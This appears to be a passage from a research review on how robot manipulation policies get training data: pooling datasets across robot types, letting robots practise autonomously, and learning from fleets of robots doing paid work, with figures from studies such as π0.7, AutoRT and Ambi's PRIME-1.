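Operators had recorded shirt folding on a small robot with two light arms. The test robot had two UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. The company had UR5e data for other tasks but none for folding laundry.

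For a baseline, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had operated various robots for an average of 375 hours but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practice. They succeeded in 80.6 percent of attempts, and π0.7 succeeded in 80 percent. On a scale that gives credit for partial folds, the operators scored 90.9 percent and the model scored 85.6 percent.

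The model did more than replay the recorded movements. Operators of the small robot usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arm. A second model helped by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Without these pictures, the first model still folded shirts, but less well.

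Simpler tasks also transferred between robots. The small robot packed a bag into a backpack and stacked plastic containers after training on UR5e recordings of those tasks. The company's earlier π0.6 could also do this, while the older π0.5 did badly. π0.7 also managed to put shirts in a grocery bag with a single UR5e arm, although the data for that task came from the two-armed robot.

This is the strongest evidence for pooling so far. Operators found the UR5e hard to control precisely, so a company could record delicate work on light, cheap arms and then have industrial arms do it. But the human baseline comes from operators' first attempts on an awkward machine. Ai and colleagues did not compare π0.7 with a policy trained on UR5e folding data, so the result does not show how much data the transfer saved. They report that π0.7 usually succeeds 60 to 80 percent of the time on tasks new to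 it or to a particular robot, and often more than 90 percent of the time on familiar ones. There was so much training data that they could not always be sure which tasks were new.

### Quality, control rates, balance and secrecy

Critics of pooling object first to the uneven quality of the data. Allshire and colleagues say that Open X-Embodiment is hard to use because its quality varies widely and its language and action labels are unreliable. Poor data may do more harm in a mixed pool than in a single robot's dataset. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), negative transfer appeared only when training combined different kinds of robot with a large amount of poor data.

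Ai and colleagues deal with this by labelling each episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time, the operator asks for fast, top-quality work without mistakes. The team tested the labels by training on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of their laundry data, and then on all of it. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but could decline when they left the labels out. The method requires people to annotate the recordings, and nobody has done that for most of the public pool.

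Robots also run at different rates. A policy's 50-step prediction covers one second of movement on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second, but 2.5 seconds on one that runs at 20. Moving 5 millimetres per step produces a speed of 0.25 metres per second on the first robot and 0.1 metres per second on the second. The shirt-folding test suggests that a large model can handle the difference, since the UR5e runs at 20 steps a second and the company's other robots at 50. For smaller models, developers might first need to convert the recordings to a common rate.

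The third complaint is that a few large datasets dominate the pool. In Open X-Embodiment, two types of robot contributed the most episodes because of a few big projects. Developers can sample those datasets less often, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did, but this doesn't add variety. *OXE-AugE* (2025) tries to add variety by erasing the robot from existing videos and drawing in a different one that follows the same path. The policy then trains on more types of robot, although no real robot of the new type touched the objects.

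The balance of robots in the pretraining data seems to matter a lot for humanoids. In *HEX* (2026), a humanoid without pretraining moved a basket from a bed to a table in 53 percent of attempts. Pretraining on only 10 to 20 percent of the mixed data from different robots cut this to zero, while pretraining on the best-balanced mixture raised it to 87 percent.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies keep their best data private. Allshire and colleagues complain that the leading systems rely on private datasets, yet they ran most of their own design comparisons on an internal collection about twice the size of the one they released. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on the Open X-Embodiment pool together with its own recordings from eight types of robot. A company like this gains from the public pool whether or not it contributes, and anything it does contribute also helps its competitors.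 University laboratories have more reason to share, because other researchers cite their datasets and build on them.

Supporters of pooling can rightly reply that a company with several types of robot can pool its own data, as Physical Intelligence does, and that public data still helps small laboratories get started. But these replies weaken the original argument. If the largest collectors don't share their data, the public pool may grow more slowly than the data from a single company's fleet.

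### How many hours on another body equal one on the target

Researchers disagree about how much pooling helps even when the data is good. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) notes that pooled training often does not significantly beat training on the target robot's data alone. *EgoX* (2026) found a gain from pretraining on data from people and several robots that was about twice as large in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones.

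The RoboNet results allow a rough check on McCormick and Beard's rule of thumb of 100 or 1,000 to one. About 93,000 episodes from other arms improved the Franka's success slightly more than 7,600 extra Franka episodes did, so the ratio is no more than about 12 episodes from other arms to one from the Franka. The same calculation for the Kuka gives about 70 to one. Both figures are upper limits, because much of the pooled data may have been redundant. They are also uncertain, because the tasks were crude and the differences in success were small.

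A controlled test would start with one target robot, a fixed set of tasks and a model that had never trained on them. Researchers would train copies on, say, 5, 10, 15 and 20 hours of target data and plot the success rates. They would then train further copies on 5 target hours plus increasing amounts from another robot, with the same operators, tasks and quality checks. The exchange rate is

r = x / (h − h₀)

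where h₀ is the target data that both policies share, x is the number of hours from the other body, and h is the number of target hours that would give the same success without them. If 5 target hours plus 30 from another robot matched 15 target hours, the 30 hours would have replaced 10, and r would be 3.

The people running the trials shouldn't know which policy they are testing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ensure this by hiding the models' names and shuffling the order of trials. The test would also need many trials, because at a success rate near 50 percent, the uncertainty is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 trials and still about 5 with 400.

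Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, came close to this design. They gave a target robot 50 demonstrations, then added a fixed budget of extra data from either other robots or the target itself. They used one budget for most comparisons, so their results rank the options but don't give a rate. More varied cameras and scenery steadily improved the policy, while more varied arms and grippers raised success only from 42 to 44 percent. Pairing helped there, with two robots performing the same task in the same scene and software matching their movements in time. An hour of paired data is therefore probably worth more than an hour from an unrelated project, even one on the same robot.

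The rate also seems to depend on how much the target robot has already learned. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, replaced the cameras and grippers on a humanoid and reused 17 hours of old recordings of it putting a flower in a vase. Trained on 4.3 hours of new data, the robot succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, with or without the old data. Trained on a separate batch of 15.6 new hours, it succeeded in 23 percent of attempts, and in 87 percent with the old data added. On an easier task, where the robot succeeded in 85 percent of attempts with new data alone, adding old data raised the success rate by only 8 percentage points.

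The larger batch of new flower data was also recorded more carefully, so quality may explain part of the jump. Still, the benefit from the same 17 hours ranged from nothing to a great deal, so a useful test would have to measure r at several values of h₀. Wang, Hou and colleagues recommend recording on the new robot until it can do the basics of a task, and only then adding old data. This cut collection time from 8 hours to 1.5 on a watering task they had held back to test the idea.

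## The case for robots that collect data on their own

Pooling gets more use out of existing recordings, but someone still has to make the recordings, and a teleoperated robot needs an operator for every hour it works. Supporters of autonomous collection want robots to practise under their own policies instead, so that one person can supervise several robots or leave them running overnight. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) accept in *AutoRT* that operators' recordings can be far more varied and more useful for learning skills, but argue that teleoperation can grow only as fast as the supply of operators.

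Robots that practise on their own also record events that demonstrations leave out. Organisers want clean demonstrations, so operators seldom record missed grasps, slips or collisions. A practising robot often experiences all three and sometimes recovers from them. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of recording on the same equipment. The robot's own attempts covered a much wider range of contacts and failures than the human recordings, which clustered around success.

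### The practice loop

A robot practising on its own repeats a loop. Software chooses a task, the robot attempts it, a success detector checks the result, the robot resets the scene, and the system stores the recording. Developers periodically retrain the policy on the new data, and the improved policy collects the next batch. If a person has to do any of the steps between attempts, the robot can run only while that person is available.

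Judging success and resetting the scene cause most of the problems. A poor success detector labels some failures as successes, which spoils the data for behaviour cloning. A failed reset can end the session.

Picking objects out of a bin avoids both problems. The robot can lift its gripper and check whether the fingers have closed on something. To reset the scene, it lets go of the object, which lands in a new position and adds some variety without extra work.

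Washing a cup is much harder to practise. As Gao and colleagues point out in their survey *Physical AI*, a robot can make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, so it needs a separate test for cleanliness. To reset the scene, it would have to dirty the cup again. If it broke the cup, someone would have to replace it.

### From one grasping project to the arm farm

*Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015) showed that a robot could practice grasping on its own at a useful scale. Grasping datasets of the time typically had a few hundred examples. The robot made 50,000 attempts over 700 robot-hours, and with the resulting model it grasped 66 percent of objects new to it.

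In 2016, Levine and colleagues at Google extended the idea to a group of arms practising in parallel, often called the arm farm. In 2018, the QT-Opt project used 580,000 attempts to improve a policy through reinforcement learning. Pinto and Gupta's robot took about 50 seconds per attempt, ten times as long as QT-Opt's arms, although the two totals may not include the time between attempts in the same way.

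Later projects tried to move beyond grasping. MT-Opt (2021) used reinforcement learning to practise several tasks at once. RoboCat (2023) began with human demonstrations, then used its own policies to generate more training examples. According to Ahn and colleagues, most autonomous collection of this period still took place in constrained laboratory settings and covered grasping, pushing, or picking up and placing objects.

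### AutoRT in four office buildings

AutoRT collected data in offices, kitchens and cafeterias that people were using. Over seven months, Google DeepMind used 53 single-arm mobile robots to record 77,000 episodes in four buildings. At the busiest point, more than 20 robots worked at once.

Each robot first drove to a spot where it was likely to find objects it could handle. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, described the scene and listed five objects. Software then chose what would control the robot:

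- a person
- a scripted program that could only pick things up
- Google's RT-2 policy

A language model proposed tasks suited to the chosen way of controlling the robot. For human operators, it was prompted to suggest difficult and creative tasks, such as putting a key into a lock. A language model then checked each proposal and gave a reason for any it rejected. The robot attempted one of the remaining tasks, and the system scored how much the recording differed from earlier ones.

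Both passes included a list of rules that the team called a robot constitution. The rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book, as well as tasks that needed two arms. Ahn and colleagues tested the rules in five scenes containing hazards such as sharp items and lifelike toy animals. With the rules in both passes, 83 percent of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible, compared with 18 percent with neither the rules nor the second pass.

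In a sample of 64 scenes from ordinary use, 88 percent of the proposals were acceptable before the second pass and 93 percent afterwards. But the second pass missed 14 of the 31 unsuitable proposals, and human operators had to reject those. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor with a deactivation switch kept every active robot in sight (Google DeepMind, 2024). One person could supervise three to five mobile robots, or up to eight that stayed in one place.

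| What controlled the robot | Episodes | Success rate | Approximate successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking program | 73,293 | 21 percent | 15,400 |
| Person | 3,060 | 82 percent | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7 percent | 44 |

The script produced about six times as many successes as the operators did, but picking something up was the only task it succeeded at. The operators' episodes also looked the most varied. All three sources produced more visual variety than Google's earlier RT-1 dataset, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to the range of places the robots visited. Staff added to the variety by scattering plastic toys, soda cans and other items around the buildings and swapping them every day.

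RT-2 did so badly in these unfamiliar places that the team used it less. When AutoRT ran autonomously, it therefore relied mostly on a simple handwritten program, which failed in most of its attempts.

To test whether the data was useful, the AutoRT team trained the RT-1 policy further on a mixture of old and new recordings. Its score rose from 0 to 3 out of 24 at picking objects from different heights, and from 1 to 3 out of 10 at wiping surfaces. When the new data included only the operators' recordings, it scored 0 and 2. The autonomous episodes may have helped a little, but these numbers are too small to show much. AutoRT provides better evidence that one person can supervise several robots than that the robots' attempts are worth training on.

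### The work behind unattended practice

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, examined how much labour autonomous practice requires and how useful the resulting data is. They trained a policy on demonstrations, let the robot practise on its own, then trained again on the demonstrations and the successful attempts combined. The project took more than 100 hours of autonomous collection and over 10,000 real-world test attempts.

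The team wanted a useful household task but had to keep choosing easier ones. A robot must already succeed some of the time before it can learn from its own successes, and reaching that point with varied laundry would have taken a great many demonstrations. They settled for folding one sock, which the robot could reset by flinging it across the table. After 250 demonstrations, the policy succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

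They then had trouble recognising a folded sock. Rules based on its shape and area were wrong about 20 percent of the time. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts was still wrong about 15 percent of the time. If it was wrong equally often on successes and failures, then out of 100 attempts it would accept about 25 of the 30 successes and 10 or 11 of the 70 failures. Almost 30 percent of the recordings it accepted would show failures.

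The team tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table surface with more friction, but the cameras still could not reliably detect a sock folded twice in a Z shape. The researchers switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, a task where a simple colour check could detect success. But the mitt seemed to lose its shape with handling, and the same policy's success rate fell over several hundred attempts. It recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so the team tied a string to it for the robot to pull.

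The researchers settled on rigid objects for their main real-world comparisons. The robot hung a roll of tape on a hook or placed a plastic nut on a peg. They think a person has to monitor the scene if resets fail even 1 percent of the time.

### Practice compared with more demonstrations

Mirchandani and colleagues then tested on two real and five simulated tasks whether the robot's successes improved the policy as much as extra demonstrations would. The table gives success rates for policies trained on three datasets: a small set of demonstrations, the same set plus the largest amount of autonomous data they tried, and a larger set of demonstrations alone.

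| Task | Demonstrations in each set | Small set | Small set plus practice | Larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang tape (real) | 20 and 50 | 44 percent | 46 percent | 80 percent |
| Put nut on peg (real) | 50 and 100 | 44 percent | 64 percent | 53 percent |
| Put square nut on peg | 10 and 50 | 15.5 percent | 16 percent | 44.5 percent |
| Put soup in basket | 2 and 5 | 16.5 percent | 45.5 percent | 54.5 percent |
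| Put book in caddy | 2 and 5 | 40.5 percent | 33 percent | 51.5 percent |
| Stack bowls | 2 and 5 | 50.5 percent | 54 percent | 83 percent |
| Put mug on plate | 2 and 5 | 58 percent | 82.5 percent | 79 percent |

On the tape task, adding 320 of the robot's own successes to its training data barely improved its success rate, while adding 30 more demonstrations raised it by 36 percentage points. The robot had reached 55 percent with only 40 autonomous successes, so the additional practice data did not help and may have done harm.

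Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that a few more demonstrations are better than ten times as much autonomous data. Their results support this on most tasks, but autonomous data did better on the real nut task, and the mug scores are too close to show which was better. Repeated rounds of practice also raised the score on the simulated soup task to 78 percent, well above the score with five demonstrations. On the two real tasks, a second round didn't improve results further.

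The gains were probably small because a policy mostly succeeds in situations it can already handle. Practice helped more when the team changed the conditions. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations hung a differently coloured roll of tape in 27 percent of attempts, which rose to 51 percent after the researchers added 50 autonomous successes with the new roll. Somebody had to change the roll, so this gain also took human effort.

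In the same experiments, a reinforcement learning method that used both recorded failures and successes did no better than discarding the failures. The failures were still useful for guiding operators, since new demonstrations from starting positions where the robot had failed helped more than those from random positions.

The Stanford policies were small, learned a single task and had no pretraining. Amin and colleagues made far better use of failures with a value function and a large pretrained model, as the first section described. The Stanford results are a strong reason for caution about simple self-imitation, but they may not apply to robots that start with broader skills.

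### Practice with pretrained policies

Yin and colleagues used a capable pretrained policy for both practice and resets. They put a few objects inside a taped square on a table. Before each attempt, a vision-language model checked whether any object had left the square. If one had, the model prompted the policy to move it back towards the centre. Otherwise, the model generated a short task, sometimes with unusual wording, because unfamiliar instructions made the robot's behaviour more varied.

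The system could run for up to eight hours without supervision, and the team collected 30 hours of data with toys, blocks and a towel. The robot didn't need precise resets because it could begin its next task from almost any arrangement of objects within reach.

The recordings were used to train a world model, a video predictor like RoboNet's. It needs no success labels, because a video of a missed grasp shows cause and effect as well as a video of a successful one. Yin and colleagues compared a model trained on six hours of demonstrations with one trained on six hours of robot practice. Both predicted successful attempts almost equally well, but the practice model's error was about 18 percent lower for missed grasps. Models trained on human recordings often predicted success when the real robot had failed.

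Yin and colleagues then improved a policy by letting it practise inside the world model, and report that its success rate on a real robot rose by up to 65 percent. This supports the claim that practice captures failures that demonstrations miss. It also suggests failures may be more useful for learning how objects behave than for direct imitation. But they acknowledge that many of the recordings were redundant and that the method needs a capable policy to begin with. The policy they used, a version of π0.5, had learned from large amounts of teleoperated data.

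*RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that need a particular starting arrangement. The system plans each task together with its reverse, then resets the scene by undoing the steps in the opposite order. If the robot pushes a yellow block into an area and stacks a red block on it, it then takes the red block off and pushes the yellow one out.

When both the task and the reset succeed, the system saves both recordings and repeats the task. If only the reset fails, it keeps the recording of the task and plans a new task from the altered scene, so collection can continue. However, the system discards failed attempts at the main task, which include some of the data that supporters of practice value most.

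There is little evidence that RADAR's resets work. In simulation the robot pushed a block successfully in all 10 attempts, but pushed and stacked blocks in only 4 of 10. The simulator restored the scene between those attempts, so the scores do not measure the robot's own resets. A real arm folded a towel and picked up a strawberry, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues give no success rates for either task. They also warn that errors compound. If the task and its reset each succeed 90 percent of the time, both succeed in only 81 percent of cycles. Some tasks, such as cutting food, cannot be reversed.

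In *Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent monitors the robot and takes over when its policy is likely to fail. The agent first tests the policy in simulation and writes small control programs for the situations the policy handles badly. If the robot tries to grasp a pen and misses, for example, the agent detects that the gripper is empty, lines it up again, grasps the pen and returns control to the policy. The system adds verified corrections to the training data, and the updated policy starts the next round.

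The team tested the method on five tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and placing earphones on a charger. Over three rounds, the share of attempts that needed the agent's help fell from 54.1 to 21.5 percent. A policy trained on 300 demonstrations had an average success rate of 32.8 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for one trained on 600. A policy trained on the original 300 plus autonomous recordings reached 79.2 percent, even with the agent's corrections switched off.

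Here, practice did work better than more demonstrations. Half of the additional recordings came from simulation, but the real ones seem to have mattered most. Adding only real recordings gave 80 percent, compared with 45.2 percent for only simulated ones. The size of the advantage per recording is less certain, because the paper's totals list 600 real autonomous recordings while the ratio in its detailed results implies 900.

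### Human minutes per useful robot-hour

Zheng and colleagues also kept unusually detailed records of human labour. Two operators made 600 demonstrations in 64 person-hours, including preparation, resets and breaks. The demonstrations lasted 24 hours in total, so each recorded hour took 160 minutes of human work. Later, one person supervised four robots for six hours while they produced 600 acceptable recordings. That is 36 seconds of human time per recording, compared with 6.4 minutes for a demonstration.

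The saving is smaller once the starting data is included. The first 300 demonstrations took 32 person-hours, which brings the total to 38 hours for 900 real recordings, or about two and a half minutes each. Zheng and colleagues did not log the time people spent preparing and debugging the simulation. They say they also reviewed and cleaned the recordings themselves, but their labour totals do not list this work separately. Their headline claim that six hours of supervision produced the equivalent of 48 hours of human data includes simulated recordings, and the real ones account for 24 of those hours.

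A simple calculation shows how labour depends on the intervention rate. Suppose a robot needs k interventions an hour, each takes m minutes, and a fraction u of the robot's time ends up in useful recordings. If the person can do other work between interventions, then:

human minutes per useful hour = k × m / u

If the person has to watch N robots the whole time, the interventions fit into the watching time, and the formula becomes:

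human minutes per useful hour = 60 / (N × u)

The figures below assume that each intervention takes three minutes and that half of the robot's time is useful.

| Interventions per robot-hour | Person on call | Person watching four robots |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 minutes | Too many for one person |
| 4 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 every 8 hours | Less than 1 minute | 30 minutes |

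When a person must keep the robots in sight, as in AutoRT, fewer interventions save labour only if that person can supervise more robots. Letting people leave saves much more labour, but it requires very reliable resets. Suppose a robot makes one attempt a minute and gets irretrievably stuck once in 100 attempts, about as often as the oven mitt did without its string. It will run for 100 minutes on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting an eight-hour night. To have a 90 percent chance, it could get stuck only about once in 4,600 attempts.

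The comparison with teleoperation also depends on how much a robot learns from each recording. At 30 minutes of labour per useful hour, watched practice needs less than a fifth of the labour that Zheng and colleagues measured for demonstrations. If the recordings are equally long, practice saves labour as long as one demonstration is worth no more than about five autonomous recordings. In the tape task, 30 demonstrations helped far more than 320 autonomous successes, so each demonstration was worth more than ten successes, and teleoperation would have taken less labour. In Zheng and colleagues' tasks, 600 to 900 real autonomous recordings, with some help from simulation, were more useful than 300 extra demonstrations. A demonstration there was probably worth about three autonomous recordings at most, so practice would take less labour.

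## The case for learning from robots already at work

Robots that practise on their own generate no revenue, and someone usually has to supply new objects and deal with failed resets. A robot doing paid work partly avoids both problems, because the customer covers its running costs and the work brings new objects, such as the next parcel on a conveyor or the next shirt in a basket. Supporters of fleet learning want to record that work and train the robots' shared policy on it. If the improved robots then attract more customers, the fleet grows and records more data, a cycle companies call a data flywheel.

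### Goldberg's proposal

Goldberg accepts that large models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that investors or the public will wait long for them. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock. Their owners save little of the data, partly because most of the work is repetitive. General-purpose robots would record more varied work, but nobody has one to deploy.

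Goldberg proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings stay much the same, such as sorting parcels. A developer would make a robot good enough to sell for one of these jobs, record its work, and then expand into similar jobs. To make the robot reliable enough, the developer would combine learned models with what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test, fix and replace one at a time. In a sorting machine, a learned model might choose where to grip a parcel while a conventional planner calculates a path for the arm. Goldberg expects purely learned systems to overtake this combination eventually, but the combination gets robots into paid work sooner.

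Goldberg's two examples are Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that makes parcel-sorting machines. Both companies rely on people for the cases their machines can't handle. Waymo's staff log in remotely to guide a car through unfamiliar situations, and Ambi's machines need help when they drop a parcel, which happens a few times an hour. He says both companies have also used their data to develop related skills, such as merging on highways and stacking parcels.

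### Ambi's 22 years of parcels

In four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data. In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg (2025) put the total at more than 200,000 operating hours, 20 times what Physical Intelligence collected for π0. These figures imply that each machine sorted about 500 parcels an hour, or one every seven seconds.

Ambi used some of this data to train PRIME-1, a model for warehouse robots. In the first stage, the model trained on 10 million pairs of images, learning to reconstruct what one camera saw from another camera's view of the same scene. This needs no human labels, and a model can do it well only if it learns the three-dimensional shape of the objects. Ambi then fine-tuned the model to measure distances from a pair of images and to predict whether suction cups would lift an item from a given spot.

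PRIME-1's error was 19 percent lower for distances and 16 percent lower for grasp predictions than that of the models Ambi was already using. When the team pretrained it on public images instead of Ambi's own, the distance error was 23 percent higher. Distance errors kept falling as the team added data, and they had used only about a tenth of what was available. This is good evidence that recordings from a job help with that job. But these are errors on test images, and Satish and colleagues do not report how many fewer parcels the machines dropped.

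The 22 years are also less comparable with teleoperated data than they seem. Ambi's machines save images of individual picks, and Satish and colleagues count well over a billion, or more than 5,000 per operating hour. By comparison, one camera filming at 20 frames a second takes 72,000 images an hour. Sources differ on how many hours the training set covers. The company's table lists 20,000 hours, while MHL News' *AI Foundation Model for Warehouse Robots* reports that the same 20 million images span 150,000 operating hours. Both could be right if Ambi took a small sample from a long period.

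Ambi's first machines learned to grasp in simulation, so deployment data improved robots that already worked. Goldberg considers simulation unreliable for manipulation in general, but it apparently worked well enough for Ambi to start a business lifting parcels by suction. Developers of robots for folding or assembly may find it harder to build a first robot that works well enough to deploy.

### How a fleet improves one policy

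Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, describe a full fleet-learning loop at the robot maker AgiBot. Sixteen two-armed robots shared one policy for eight tasks, which ranged from restocking shelves to brewing tea. The loop had six steps:

1. Each robot worked under the current policy and recorded its camera images, joint positions and commands.
2. When an attempt went wrong, a person could take over, and the correction became part of the recording.
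3. The robot uploaded the finished episode with a label for success or failure.
4. The training system drew a mixture of new episodes and older data, which included demonstrations and past failures.
5. A central computer used the mixture to update the policy.
6. The robots downloaded the new version and carried on.

The fleet ran for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. On the four longest tasks, which took three to five minutes each, a policy trained only on demonstrations scored 68 percent on average. Reinforcement learning on existing recordings raised the score to 79 percent, and adding the fleet's new data raised it to 91 percent. The scoring gave half credit for a step that needed a second try, so these are not rates of flawless completion. All eight tasks were tests set by the researchers.

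The fourth step, selection, matters more as a fleet grows. Most of a working robot's day is routine, and a developer has to decide which parts to store, label and learn from. Interventions help because each one marks a moment that was difficult for the policy. But they don't mark failures that nobody notices at the time, such as a badly folded shirt at the bottom of a pile.

### Recap

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published Recap, the method described in the first section, which Amin and colleagues used to train π∗0.6 with a value function and advantage labels. Recap learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections, which an expert makes by taking over when the robot goes wrong. Corrections always get a positive label, on the assumption that experts correct well. The value function still labels the rest of the episode, including the part that led to the mistake.

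In Amin and colleagues' example, a robot making espresso picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle. This causes trouble only later, when the robot tries to lock the basket into the machine. A correction at that point shows how to rescue the attempt, while the value function can trace the problem to the original grasp, because the robot's prospects worsened there.

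Corrections alone would not be enough. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts vary in how well they correct, and it is hard to teach a robot to be faster by interrupting it. With Recap, the robot learns finer improvements, such as speed, from its own experience.

For espresso and varied laundry, Recap more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved failures compared with the same model after training on demonstrations for the task, so the gains came from data the robots collected while working. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50 percent. Building cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

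The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory uses to pack chocolates. People still labelled the outcomes, corrected the robots and reset the scenes. The team fine-tuned a separate policy for each task, so the results don't show whether learning to make coffee would help a robot with laundry.

### Google's waste sorters

Google had tried fleet learning in working buildings several years earlier. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao et al., 2023) describes mobile robots that moved misplaced items between recycling, compost and landfill bins. Twenty robots practised in "robot classrooms" on waste that staff had set out. Another 23 sorted what office workers had thrown away at 30 waste stations in three office buildings. The team deployed a policy, collected data for a week, retrained on everything recorded so far, and sent the new version to the robots.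 The training set eventually reached 9,527 hours.

The classroom robots recorded 540,000 episodes in 4 months, while the office robots, which were doing real work, recorded 32,500 in 14 months. The two groups had a similar number of robots, so the classroom robots recorded about 58 times as many episodes per month. A working robot can record only when there is work to do, and the offices were often nearly empty because of the Covid pandemic.

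The real-world data improved performance. In tests modelled on difficult office scenes, the final policy sorted 84 percent of misplaced objects, compared with 67 percent for a policy trained only in simulation. When Herzog and colleagues set up the same kind of scene in the classroom and the office, the robots succeeded about 93 percent of the time in each, so the change of location did not by itself reduce performance.

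Ordinary office waste was harder. The robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53 and 52 percent during two quiet periods, but by only 39 percent when more people came back to the offices. The size of the drop is uncertain because the earlier figures come from 15 and 51 station visits, compared with 277 for the last one. But busier offices plausibly made the task harder, since the robots now encountered overflowing bins, tightly packed objects and packaging too large for their grippers. A fleet's results can therefore get worse as deployment widens, even while its policy improves.

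### Laundry and orders for paying customers

Google's robots worked in its own offices. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that use its models to serve paying customers. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies have remote staff who take over when a robot gets stuck.

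Weave tested two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model, both fine-tuned to fold laundry but only one pretrained on data that included Weave's recordings. That version had 42 percent fewer episodes of repeatedly missing a grasp, and staff had to intervene half as often per load. Ultra reports that adding its own data to pretraining also increased how many items its robots packed per hour. One of its robots worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

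These results are the most direct evidence that paid work can improve the robots doing it, but they are limited. Weave and Ultra reported their own results, Weave doesn't say how many loads it tested, and the 96.4 percent figure comes from one shift. Each company's data improved the task it came from, so neither test shows that data from folding shirts helps a robot pack orders.

### Shared learning across 96 robots

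A much larger experiment followed in October 2026, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* by Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues. They wanted a fleet to keep improving without more operators to correct it. They used up to 96 AgiBot robots on five tasks. The longest was phone packaging, in which a robot puts a manual, cable, charger, case and phone into a box and closes the lid.

The policy imitated only successful attempts, and failures determined which parts of them it trained on most. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended. It then searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments and trained more often on the ten or so closest matches. For example, if one robot fumbles while lowering a charger into its slot, the shared policy gets more training on how other robots lowered the charger correctly.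 In a test with 16 robots, the policy succeeded in 87 percent of attempts with this search and 64 percent without it.

With 96 robots, success at phone packaging rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. With the largest fleet tested on each task, average success across all five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent. Yu and colleagues ran 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data, which makes the result fairly convincing for robots of the same model.

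With a small fleet of eight robots, the policy became worse than its starting point at phone packaging and stool assembly. The researchers suspect that a small fleet had too few successes to match the variety of its failures. Every robot ran for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of many different robots from that of more data.

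The 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes in one working day. A fault interrupted part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3 percent of robot time to faults because the other robots kept working. If every robot had waited for the slowest one before each update, the fleet would have collected about a third as many episodes.

People still labelled every outcome, reset the scenes and watched for safety. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out a task, and most of the others were probably waiting for a person. People had also done much of the teaching beforehand. Policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 36 percent of the time on average, and operators' corrections had raised this to 81 percent before the robots began to learn from their own attempts. The 16 percentage points gained from those attempts may still matter most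 to a customer, because they cut failures from 19 in 100 attempts to fewer than 3. It is unknown whether the method would work as well on customers' premises, where objects vary more and nobody stands by to reset the scene.

### Waymo's mileage in hours

Waymo shows how much data machines can produce once they are good enough for paid work. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is about 18 million hours at an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, including stops, or about 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Waymo had earlier reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week. At 15 miles an hour, that is about 267,000 hours a week, more than Ambi's machines recorded in four years.

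Almost none of this driving data would teach a robot to fold a towel. A car has only a few controls, mainly steering, acceleration and braking, and has to avoid contact, while a robot that handles objects has to manage grip, friction and the way materials bend. A car's logs contain no finger positions or contact forces, and its cameras show roads from several metres away. A model might learn something general from them about how objects move, but it would still need other data to learn manipulation. Waymo is a precedent for Goldberg's business plan, but its recordings do little to fill the gap in data for robot arms.

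### Whether the loop sustains itself

Paid work produces repetitive data, which is a problem for a data flywheel. Customers want a robot to do one job reliably, so its millionth parcel adds little to what the policy learned from the first few hundred thousand. Goldberg proposes expanding step by step into related skills. Ambi has based its new stacking system on PRIME-1, but Satish and colleagues do not report how much data this saved. Developers that supply models to many companies may be better placed, because they can combine laundry data from one customer with packing data from another. The shirt-folding test with π0.7 suggests that a large model can transfer skills between robots, but nobody has shown that training on a collection of narrow commercial jobs produces general ability.

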